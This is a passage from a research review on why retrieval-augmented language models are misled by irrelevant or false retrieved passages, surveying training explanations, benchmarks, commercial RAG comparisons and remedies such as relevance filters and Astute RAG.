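These experiments support the claim that training on useful passages teaches a model to rely on passages, but they don't test irrelevant passages separately. Lee and colleagues assume that the context is reliable and relevant, and leave noisy context to future work. Their closest test increased the number of search results to as many as 20. The context-trained model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank. They suggest that this model was more easily distracted, but the extra passages could also have helped the other model more.

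Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) tested distracting passages in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five Vicuna and Llama 2 models only on gold passages, then gave them high-ranking search results that lacked the answer. Accuracy with these results fell on the easier question sets, as the explanation predicts. However, the fall was often small, and distracting passages had already lowered accuracy before fine-tuning, so this training made an existing weakness somewhat worse.

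*Dancing in Chains* (2024) describes another way such training could increase steering. Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a passage made it more faithful to its context but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. A model trained this way might therefore follow an unhelpful passage partly because it has become worse at obeying instructions such as "Use your own knowledge if the passage doesn't help."

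### Whether ordinary training looks like this

Unlike Lee and colleagues' context-trained condition, most instruction tuning includes few examples that depend on context supplied by the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found this pattern in three instruction-tuning datasets and suggests that models consequently learn to give the user's text too little weight. Adding a special marker to the context-dependent training examples and to the prompt at test time improved performance on tasks that need the context.

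In 2024, Goyal and colleagues described a related effect that they called context-parametric inversion. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, models relied less on passages that contradicted their knowledge as instruction tuning continued. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* explains that this happens because the model already knows the answers to many training examples, so training on them strengthens its memory instead of its use of context. When the model already knows the answer, *m* in the calculation above is close to *p*, and the gain from using even a useful passage is small.

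These findings count against the explanation from training data, because if instruction tuning mainly taught models to trust passages, more of it should make them rely on passages more. Both results can be true of different data, since Goyal and colleagues' effect comes from examples that the model can answer without the passage. But a developer's full data mixture could make a model rely on passages more or less, and few developers publish theirs. Instruction tuning can also teach a model to abstain, as the tuned Gemma model did where its base version answered.

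Pretraining is a further objection, because models do see irrelevant text there. To fill a fixed-length window, developers often join unrelated documents end to end. A recipe for lentil soup may come just before a biography of Lincoln, and the recipe won't help the model predict Lincoln's date of birth. Training should therefore reward ignoring it. (A method called in-context pretraining puts related documents together instead, so that earlier documents are more often useful.)

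This exposure may teach less than it seems to. A special token usually marks the boundary between documents, so a model can learn to discount everything before that token without judging whether the text is relevant. Some developers also block attention across the boundary. No such boundary separates a search result from the question in a prompt. Names and unusual words also tend to recur within a document, so raising the score of words that have already appeared usually helps. This may explain the contextual entrainment in Niu and colleagues' experiments. If so, a lack of unhelpful passages in later training is only part of the reason models follow irrelevant text.

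### The answer that training rewards

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which trains a model on irrelevant, useful and altered passages. When the passage is irrelevant, the target is the answer the model gives without a passage, right or wrong. The target is the correct answer for a useful passage and the altered answer for an altered one. After each answer, the model writes a label such as "(irrelevant context)".

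One example in the KAFT paper asks how British art survived in Normandy. The passage says that Norman art in Britain survives mainly as stonework or metalwork. The original T5 model copied that phrase, which answers a different question. After KAFT, the model replied "In museums (irrelevant context)". That may not be correct either, but it didn't come from the passage.

Li and colleagues compared KAFT with two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning on T5 and PaLM models of 3 to 540 billion parameters. One used only relevant passages. The other, which they call noisy fine-tuning, used as many irrelevant passages as KAFT did but kept the correct answer as the target. They measured how often each model avoided copying its answer from a passage that didn't answer the question.

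Fine-tuning on relevant passages alone did the most damage, and noisy fine-tuning did only slightly less. With the largest PaLM model, KAFT avoided copying six times as often as noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times as often as the original model, so the noisy version avoided copying only about a quarter as often as the original.

The comparison with noisy fine-tuning is evidence that exposure to irrelevant passages isn't enough to teach a model to ignore them, and the calculation above suggests why. If the model doesn't know the correct answer, it gains nothing by setting the passage aside, since *m* is as low as *u*. KAFT defines the closed-book answer as correct, so the model always gains by setting an irrelevant passage aside.

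Part of KAFT's advantage may come from training the model to write the relevance label. The altered passages don't explain it, because adding them slightly reduced robustness. The measure also favours the original models, because it counts a response as copied only if at least half of the response's words, ignoring common ones, appear in the passage. A long, rambling answer can therefore copy from the passage without being counted. Fine-tuning on short extracted answers may make copying more common, but it also makes copying easier to detect.

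Noisy training also made models worse at following relevant passages. Li and colleagues gave the models altered passages for questions that every model could answer without a passage. These results are for models trained without altered passages.

| Training data | PaLM 62B follows the passage | T5 XXL follows the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as target, whether or not the passage supports it | 15% | 37% |
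| Passages sorted by whether they contain the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Stricter check, and TriviaQA left out | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's passages come from a search component, and some contain the right words without supporting the answer. Question-answering data of this kind therefore includes unhelpful passages, contrary to the first step of the explanation. When the model already knows the answer to a training question, it learns from these passages to disregard passages in general. But the same model still took its answers from the text on the unanswerable questions in the copying test, many of which it presumably couldn't answer from memory.

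### A thousand mixed examples

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) offer a simpler version of the explanation in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They argue that language models are not trained with retrieved passages at all, so some brittleness is to be expected.

An initial reading of 240 cases in which Llama-2-13B had been right without a passage and wrong with an unhelpful one showed that the passage had caused the error in 73% of them. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Most of the random passages that led to errors therefore did so without containing the wrong answer, and a model that had only learned not to copy would still make those errors.

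Yoran and colleagues first tried a remedy that needed no training. A separate model with 407 million parameters checked whether the passage supported the answer. If it didn't, the system used the answer the language model had given without the passage. With this filter, top search results no longer hurt performance on any of the five question sets, but they also helped less. The researchers then examined cases where the filter rejected a passage that had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the filter was wrong because the passage did support the answer. In some of the others, the language model had combined the passage with what it had learned in training.

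They then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 Natural Questions examples, and on around 1,500 examples for each of two other question sets. Each example included a passage that was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, and the target was always the correct continuation. When given random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without passages.

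A second comparison isolates the effect of training on unhelpful passages. The model with mixed training scored higher than a model fine-tuned only on top search results, by 0.2 points when the test passage was a top result, 0.4 when it was low-ranked and 3.2 when it was random. Most of the benefit came with random passages, which are the easiest to recognise as useless. The comparison may understate the effect because top search results are sometimes unhelpful too.

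Worked examples in a prompt can also lead a model to rely on irrelevant passages, without any training. When every example included the top search result, the model did worse on unhelpful passages than it did with the other prompts, including one whose examples had no passages. Yoran and colleagues conclude that the examples led the model to overuse irrelevant context. A few useful passages can therefore make a model more likely to rely on the next one, much as training does under this explanation.

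Shen and colleagues set the share of distracting passages in the training data to 0%, 20% or 50%. The distracting passages replaced gold passages, so the number of examples stayed the same. The researchers prompted the model to use its own knowledge if the passage didn't help. Accuracy with distracting passages rose steadily with their share in training. At 50%, it came close to the level without retrieval on three of the five question sets. It remained below that level on questions that require several linked facts and on questions within a conversation.

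Accuracy with gold passages stayed about the same even though the models had trained on half as many of them, and it sometimes improved on the questions with linked facts, so the models hadn't learned to ignore every passage. Shen and colleagues infer that the models can judge relevance implicitly while answering, and that a separate judgement may be unnecessary. But the experiment measured only the answers, so the models may have become better at recognising distracting passages, or they may have recognised them all along and learned to ignore them. Amiraz and colleagues' training on hard distractors leaves the same question open.

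### Training on harder distractions

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems about shops on different campuses, controlling the number of irrelevant facts and the length of the reasoning. In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, so the answer is four. The irrelevant sentences give the numbers of other shops, often calculated from the relevant numbers.

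They trained five versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems each, with different levels of distraction. The table shows how often every step of a solution was correct on problems of up to 15 steps, the range used in training.

| Distraction in training | Test problems with irrelevant facts | Test problems without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Light | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% |
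| Heavy | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture of levels | 73.2% | 78.1% |

A model trained only on problems without irrelevant facts solved such problems well, but lost more than half of that accuracy when irrelevant facts were added. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong quantities rather than from arithmetic errors. It used the right set of quantities in only 41.3% of the problems with irrelevant facts. In the rest, it included a number it didn't need or left out one it needed.

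Adding more distraction during training didn't always improve results. Light and medium levels lowered scores on clean problems by 13 to 15 points, while the heavy level didn't lower them. On problems that contained irrelevant facts and were longer than any in training, the model trained without distraction scored 13.2%, compared with 6.9% for light, 7.2% for medium and 18.6% for heavy distraction. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors help more than varied ones. Their results fit that conclusion, but with only one small model, it's hard to rule out that some of the unevenness comes from the particular training runs.

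These problems also help the training work because, unlike in retrieval, the model can't answer from memory. The text contains the whole problem, so the model can't ignore it and has to select the relevant parts in every example. In retrieval, a model can answer a question such as when Lincoln was born without reading any passage.

### How a model can learn to distrust everything

The shortcut is the main worry with training against false passages. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MIST, to detect it. Each of its 1,000 questions comes in four versions: one with no added text, one with a hint towards a wrong answer, one with a matching hint towards the correct answer, and one with related text that favours neither. The hints take forms such as an answer key, a lecture note or a retrieved document.

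Wrong hints lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points across 23 models, while irrelevant text had little effect on most of them. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% without added text and 96.1% with irrelevant text. When given a wrong hint, it switched to a wrong answer on 10.5% of the questions it had got right. That rate was 25.5% when the hint looked like a retrieved document and zero when it was given as the user's opinion. The irrelevant text was an easy test, though, because annotators had to keep out any decisive name or number.

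Sun and colleagues trained two small models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches from pairs of responses. For a better response *r*⁺ and a worse one *r*⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(*r*⁺) ÷ π₀(*r*⁺)) − log(π(*r*⁻) ÷ π₀(*r*⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, β sets the strength, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. If training doubles the better response's probability and halves the worse one's, the bracket rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

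The pairs came from questions that the original model answered correctly without a hint but wrongly with a misleading one. One version of the training used these pairs only with the misleading hint in the prompt. The other, SCOPE, used them equally with all four kinds of prompt. Sun and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt without training the model.

| Model and method | No added text | Wrong hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Right answers lost to wrong hints |
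|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Trained on wrong hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
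| Trained on wrong hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |

After training on wrong hints only, Llama scored 56.4% when given correct hints, down from 78.5%. Sun and colleagues describe this as broad distrust of context. Llama scored 70.9% without any hints, so it did worse than it would have by ignoring them. It seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint suggests. That was always right in its training data, just as trusting the passage is always right when every passage is useful. Qwen showed much less of this effect, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

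A model that ignored all added text would score very well on most measures. Qwen would score 94.5% in every column, above SCOPE's average of 92.0%, and would lose no correct answers to wrong hints. It would lose points only in the correct-hint column, and fewer than four, because the questions in MIST can be answered without help. Such a model would do far worse in retrieval, where it would fail on almost every fact newer than its training data. A fair test of robustness therefore needs gold passages with facts that the model doesn't know.

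The ablation experiments provide little evidence about irrelevant text specifically. Leaving the irrelevant-text pairs out of Qwen's training lowered its accuracy with irrelevant text from 94.3% to 93.2%, which is close to the uncertainty in the measurement. On 300 arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence, Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.7% with SCOPE and to 90.0% after training on wrong hints only. Llama therefore improved at handling irrelevant sentences without training on any, which weakens the idea that models follow such text because they have seen too little of it.

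Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar benefit with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a reward for correct ones. In their experiments, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, either suggested by the user or given by the model. Training with ordinary prompts did not make models resist these errors. Adding made-up errors to the training conversations improved performance on prompts containing errors by 43–60% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

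This supports the claim about incentives. A reward for correct answers doesn't teach a model to reject bad context unless the training prompts contain some. But a wrong answer in a conversation is more like a false passage than like an irrelevant one. A model may also defer to a user, or stay consistent with its own earlier answers, for reasons that don't apply to search results.

### Why a cure does not establish the cause

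Training on unhelpful passages can reduce steering whatever its cause, so a reduction doesn't show that steering arose because the original training lacked such passages. If steering comes from attention heads that learned in pretraining to promote repeated words, fine-tuning could weaken those heads or strengthen something that outweighs them. The improvement would look the same under either explanation.

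In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the prompt warning removed most of the errors that SCOPE removed, without changing the models' weights. The models could therefore already resist many wrong hints without being trained on bad ones. Yoran and colleagues' success with about 1,000 examples also suggests that fine-tuning mostly brought out an existing ability, although they didn't measure recognition before and after.

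Experiments that make the problem worse are better evidence of a cause. Li and colleagues increased copying by fine-tuning on relevant passages. Shen and colleagues found that training on gold passages lowered accuracy when distracting passages were present, and Yoran and colleagues got a similar effect from examples in a prompt. In each case, showing a model useful passages made it more likely to follow useless ones. But Shen and colleagues' models had the weakness before this training, and KAFT's results depend more on the target answer than on whether irrelevant passages are present. The evidence therefore best supports an explanation based on what training rewards, and gives little support to the idea that models haven't seen enough irrelevant text.

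None of these experiments tests the last step of the explanation, that models learn to recognise irrelevant passages without that recognition controlling their answers. Testing this step requires measuring recognition and steering in the same models.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same questions, with the same number and length of passages. Only the share of unhelpful passages would differ between copies, say 0%, 25% and 50%. For each unhelpful passage, the target would be the base model's closed-book answer, so that the training doesn't also teach new facts. Shen and colleagues' design comes close to this.

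The copies would then answer questions whose answers they all know, using prompts that include unhelpful passages and allow answers from memory. Separate requests and probes would measure whether the copies recognise that the passages are irrelevant. Other prompts would include passages that contain the correct answer, based on facts newer than the training data, to detect a model that had learned to ignore every passage.

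These invented results show why both measurements matter. The switch rates are what remains after subtracting the rate with neutral text.

| Model | Recognises unhelpful passages | Switches when it recognises them | Switches when it does not | Switches overall | Uses new facts in gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on useful passages only | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Learned to act on recognition | 80% | 10% | 70% | 22% | 95% |
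| Learned to recognise more | 96% | 20% | 70% | 22% | 95% |
| Learned to ignore passages | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The second and third models have the same overall switch rate, so measuring only their answers wouldn't distinguish them. Only the second result would support the explanation from training data, because recognition stayed the same but had more effect on the answer. The third result would mean that the original model's problem was partly poor recognition. The fourth model has the lowest switch rate and would be useless for retrieval.

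Real results would be harder to interpret. A model that recognises more passages will have harder ones in its "recognised" group, which could raise the switch rate there even if its control had improved. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the models only on passages that all of them recognise. They would also need several training runs at each share, since differences of two or three points, like some of those in Yoran and colleagues' results, can arise by chance in training.

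The choice of base model also matters, because a commercial chat model has already been instruction-tuned on unknown data, and all its copies would share the effects. Starting from a base model with published pretraining data would avoid this. Repeating the experiment with related and unrelated documents grouped together in pretraining would test whether the habit begins in pretraining.

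## Evidence from complete retrieval systems and trials of remedies

Most of the experiments so far used passages that researchers had picked or written. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how often ordinary search returns misleading passages. They searched 27 million Wikipedia passages in four ways, using questions from three standard sets, and computed Amiraz and colleagues' distracting-effect score for every result that lacked the answer. As before, a passage counted as a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8.

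| Search method | Hard distractor in top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 37.1% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| Word matching, reranked | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Vectors | 49.8% | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| Vectors, reranked | 52.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

With vector search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. With the best method, the share ranged from 45% on TriviaQA to 76% on Natural Questions and PopQA. Better search methods returned more hard distractors, but they also found more gold passages, and accuracy was 20 points higher with the best method than with the worst.

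Hard distractors made errors more likely in a controlled test by Cuconasu and colleagues, but they lowered accuracy by only 5 to 8 points, so most correct answers stayed correct. The data therefore don't support their conclusion that search returns passages that lower accuracy on more than 60% of questions.

Web search has the same problem. For *Astute RAG* (2025), Wang, Wan and colleagues collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question with and without the passages. Only one of its two answers was right on 19.2% of the questions, and in 52.6% of those cases the right answer was the one given with the passages. Retrieval therefore corrected the answer to about 10.1% of all questions and spoiled the answer to about 9.1%. Because these changes nearly cancelled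 out, accuracy rose by only one point, from 54.5% to 55.5%.

### Why reordering the passages hardly helps

Language models tend to use the first and last passages in a prompt more than those in the middle, so some systems place the top search results at the beginning and end. Cuconasu and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt contained one gold passage and four weak distractors. Accuracy was 82.7% with the gold passage last and 79.0% with it second.

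A distractor's position also affects how much it misleads the model. In one example, the question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and a gold passage gave the correct year, 2002. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games was in fifth place, but 2002 when the researchers moved that passage to third.

Real search systems rank both gold passages and hard distractors near the top, so moving the top results into favoured positions gives both more influence on the answer. Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.7% accuracy with an order designed to favour gold passages and 71.0% with a random order. None of the orders tested did significantly better than random for any of the four models.

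The two effects may cancel out, as Cuconasu and colleagues argue, but there are other reasons to expect little benefit. Search often returns several gold passages, and one of them is likely to be in a good position whatever the order. Even in the controlled test, the best position scored less than 4 points higher than the worst.

### Three commercial systems and 18 missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to test whether a system would decline to answer, and counted any answer as a violation, even a correct one.

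| System | Language model | Declines, all questions | Right when it answers | Violations in 54 trials | Violations that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 (98.1%) | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 (16.7%) | 6 |

The paper once gives the range of violation rates as 0–98%, but the lowest rate it measured was 16.7%. Google's system clearly differs from the other two. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI effectively differ by a single question, because repeating a question three times adds little independent evidence.

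According to do Rosario and colleagues, the contrast comes from each system's policy when search finds little. Apart from the 18 questions, 89% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came when its search returned no sources. Google's search attached text to nearly every request, and the system answered nearly every time. However, the prompts for OpenAI and Google included an instruction to decline if the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's did not. Google's system was therefore answering against its instructions, and calling this a policy doesn't explain why it did so. The products also use different language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the rest of the system.

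The authors disclose their employer, published their logs, and had three models grade the answers without knowing which product had produced them. OpenAI's product came first in their main ranking. One scoring choice does favour their own product, though. The main score is

score = share right − 4 × share wrong

and it treats a correct answer to one of the 18 questions as wrong. On this score, OpenAI gets 0.862, Google 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. If correct answers counted as correct, the scores would be about 0.872, 0.848 and 0.777. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, the published ranking puts CustomGPT.ai above Google, but counting correct answers as correct would reverse that order. The authors' rule makes sense for a buyer who wants answers only from the documents. It makes less sense for one who just wants correct answers.

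A model that answers correctly from memory also hasn't been steered by the retrieved passages. Google's system answered incorrectly in 20 of the 54 trials, but the test doesn't show whether a retrieved passage caused those errors or whether the model had recognised that its passages were useless.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

One remedy is to test whether the passages are sufficient before the answering model sees them. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, first left this decision to the answering model, telling twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered an average of 63.6% of the questions with insufficient passages, ranging from 40.0% to 99.3%, and refused to answer 13.9% of the questions with sufficient passages.

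Models do much better when nothing in the prompt comes close to an answer. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five non-relevant documents per question. Two recognised the problem more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so 94% of the time.

Many of Chen, Hua and Xiao's passages were near misses, which were on the right subject but lacked the answer. In their example, the question "When was Parasite's director born?" can be answered from one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director and another that gives his year of birth. A near miss replaces the second passage with one about an award the film won.

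Their checker, called RINSE, combines three scores. One measures whether each part of the question has a match in some passage. Another comes from a small reading model that looks for a stretch of text it prefers to "no answer". The third is a probe-like reading of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's hidden state after it has read the passages together. Scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE corrects for that before adding them up:

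sufficiency = Σ (raw score − score expected for that many passages) ÷ standard deviation

RINSE scored the sufficient set of passages above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 78.4%. The comparison favours RINSE, because Luna's output was limited to yes or no and each tie counted as half a success. With passages from real search methods, the results were closer, with RINSE at 81.3% and Luna at 80.0%.

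A deployed system has to judge a single set of passages, which is harder than ranking two. When the researchers placed RINSE in front of the twelve models, the share of cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the passages were insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when they were sufficient. RINSE therefore stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers and a tenth of the supported ones. If an unsupported answer does as much harm as a supported one does good, RINSE is worthwhile only when more than 7.8 ÷ (7.8 + 12.5) = 38% of questions have insufficient passages.

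*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) offers a reason why small checkers struggle. Judging relevance requires combining information from three or more tokens, such as a film, its director and a date, which the paper argues may take many layers.

The check can also follow the drafting of an answer or be trained into the answering model. *SURE-RAG* (2026) checks a drafted answer against the passages and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains the answering model on matched prompts that keep the question fixed and vary whether the passages support the answer. It reports that this eliminated unsupported answers on four datasets and preserved accuracy when the passages gave support. Training could make a separate check unnecessary, but builders would have to repeat it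 for each new model and may not be able to train a closed one.

### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

Astute RAG first asks the model to write a passage from memory, or to say that it has no reliable information. The model then groups this passage and the search results by whether they agree, with each passage labelled as memory or search. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable one. The method doesn't reject passages before the model answers.

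In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, as did one search result. Four other results named Jason Lee, and the model grouped the remaining five as irrelevant. It answered Jason Lee, so the method can correct the model's memory as well as protect it.

| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | Self-Route | Astute RAG |
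|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% |

Self-Route is an older method that switches between answering with and without passages. For Claude, always choosing correctly between those two answers would give 55.5 + 9.1 = 64.6%, and Astute RAG came within 3 points of that. It also got some questions right that both answers had got wrong. With Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model, Astute RAG did no better than Self-Route. Wang, Wan and colleagues say their method depends on strong reasoning and instruction-following.

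In another test, Claude answered questions where none of the five passages helped. It scored more than 50 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with no passages, but came close to its no-passage score with Astute RAG.

The original passages stay in the prompt even after the model has called them irrelevant. By default, the model does the grouping and gives its final answer in a single request. Some models can therefore act on a judgement they have just written down, as Gemini did with Context-Driven Decomposition. Wang, Wan and colleagues report that their single-request method added less than 5% to the cost. The models they tested date from 2024, and stronger ones may benefit more from the method or need it less.

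### Gains in one condition and losses in another

A remedy that makes a model trust its passages less should improve its answers when the passages are unhelpful and worsen them when the passages are gold. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this trade-off in *CUB* by testing seven methods on up to nine models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, with distracting passages taken from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage.

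| Method | Gold: correct | False: follows passage | Distracting: keeps closed-book answer | Distracting: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 65.0% | 31.0% | 47.1% |
| Best of 12 prompts | 75.8% | 66.7% | 29.1% | 46.0% |
| Separate relevance check | 66.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuning on mixed passages | 59.6% | 52.7% | 48.1% | 35.3% |
| Switching off memory heads | 75.3% | 64.4% | 26.9% | 44.1% |
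| Switching off context heads | 76.4% | 66.1% | 30.9% | 47.7% |
| COIECD decoding | 76.2% | 60.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| ACD decoding | 76.3% | 62.1% | 44.6% | 49.3% |

The benchmark counts following a false passage as a success, since the passage might contain an update. A builder worried about false passages should prefer a low score on this measure.

The two decoding methods compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passage. COIECD checks for signs of a conflict between them and is meant to favour the passage when it finds one. ACD mixes the two sets of probabilities, with weights that depend on how uncertain each is. In this test, ACD made the model keep its closed-book answer more often without hurting its performance with gold passages. In a fact-checking task, however, it lowered the same model's accuracy with gold evidence from 87.8% to 76.2%. Switching off the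 attention heads that read context had little effect on Natural Questions but lowered the fact-checking accuracy to 3.1%.

By contrast, methods that increase reliance on the passage make models more susceptible to irrelevant passages. On simple statements of fact, the best prompt raised the rate at which Qwen followed false statements from 25.9% to 98.6%, but lowered the rate at which it kept its own answer after a random statement from 84.5% to 35.3%. Hagström and colleagues chose prompts by average score over all kinds of passage, so a large gain on one kind could outweigh a large loss on another. A builder who expects mostly irrelevant passages would choose a different prompt.

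The separate relevance check more than doubled how often the model kept its closed-book answer when given a distracting passage, but accuracy on those questions fell by 6 points. The closed-book answer was often wrong, and the "distracting" passage sometimes helped. For 14% of these passages, at least five of the nine models switched to the right answer, so annotators had probably missed some gold passages. The check also rejected 19% of the real gold passages, which lowered accuracy by 10 points. For Command A, a larger model from Cohere, the check raised accuracy from 33.8% to 40.4% with distracting passages and lowered it from 79.2% to 74.3% with gold ones.

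### When relying on the passage is the wrong aim

Whether a model should rely more on the passage depends on what the user asked for. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the underlying facts fixed and varied the task. Some tasks required the model to answer only from the passage, and others only from memory. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believed that a boulder had caused them, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

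When told to use only its memory, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. The plausible answers came from real sources and were often acceptable, so switching to them was more a failure to follow the instruction than a factual error. GPT-5.2 didn't fully follow the opposite instruction either. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model's own answer.

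The researchers then expanded the contradicting passage to explain why it disagreed with the model's view. This improved performance on passage-only tasks but worsened it on memory-only ones. They report the same trade-off for repeating the passage several times, but their detailed results show improvements on passage-only tasks and little extra distraction on memory-only ones. Their evidence of harm is stronger for explanations than for repetition. A system that handles both kinds of request shouldn't apply either change to every prompt.

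### Removing a passage in a separate step

If a model's recognition that a passage is irrelevant doesn't control its answer, a better judge won't help much while the passage remains in the prompt. It is safer to judge each passage in a separate request and have ordinary software delete those that fail, because a deleted passage can't steer the answering model. Masking attention heads and reminding the model to be critical both leave the passage in the prompt. Reading the results in windows, as Wang, Ma and Kumar did, separates the passages but still relies on the answering model to decline when they are irrelevant.

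*CUB* contains a fairly direct test of this design, using random statements of fact as the unhelpful passages.

| Model | Judges the random statement irrelevant | Changes its answer anyway | Changes its answer with the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 99.9% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.9% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 99.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Command A | 99.9% | 95.9% | 0.1% |

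The models recognised nearly every statement as irrelevant, so nearly all the changed answers must have followed passages that the same model could recognise as irrelevant. Hagström and colleagues don't report this conditional rate, but it must be close to the third column. Acting on the relevance judgement in a separate step removed almost all the steering.

Command A's score of 95.9% is mostly due to the prompt, which labelled each statement "Fact:" and gave no instruction about irrelevant ones. A different prompt lowered the score to 51.6%. The score also covers only the first token, and the test had no neutral text for comparison.

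The design works less well when the judgement is poor. On Natural Questions, the four models correctly rejected only 26% to 59% of the distracting passages. They also confused irrelevance with falsehood. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 10.7% of false statements of fact as relevant, often because it disagreed with them. Rejecting passages for this reason protects against false ones but would also block updates, so the judge should assess whether a passage addresses the user's question separately from whether it is true.

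A filter's errors matter in both directions. Let *s* be the share of questions whose passage is unhelpful, *c* the share of unhelpful passages that the filter catches, and *d* the share of gold passages that it discards. The model is right with probability *g* when it has a gold passage, *u* when it has an unhelpful one, and *m* when it has none. Then

change in accuracy = *s* × *c* × (*m* − *u*) − (1 − *s*) × *d* × (*g* − *m*)

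Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have an unhelpful passage and 600 have a gold one, with *g* = 90%, *m* = 50% and *u* = 35%. The filter catches 80% of the unhelpful passages and discards 10% of the gold ones.

| Passage | Questions | Correct without filter | Correct with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, caught | 320 | 112 | 160 |
| Unhelpful, missed | 80 | 28 | 28 |
| Gold, kept | 540 | 486 | 486 |
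| Gold, discarded | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 704 |

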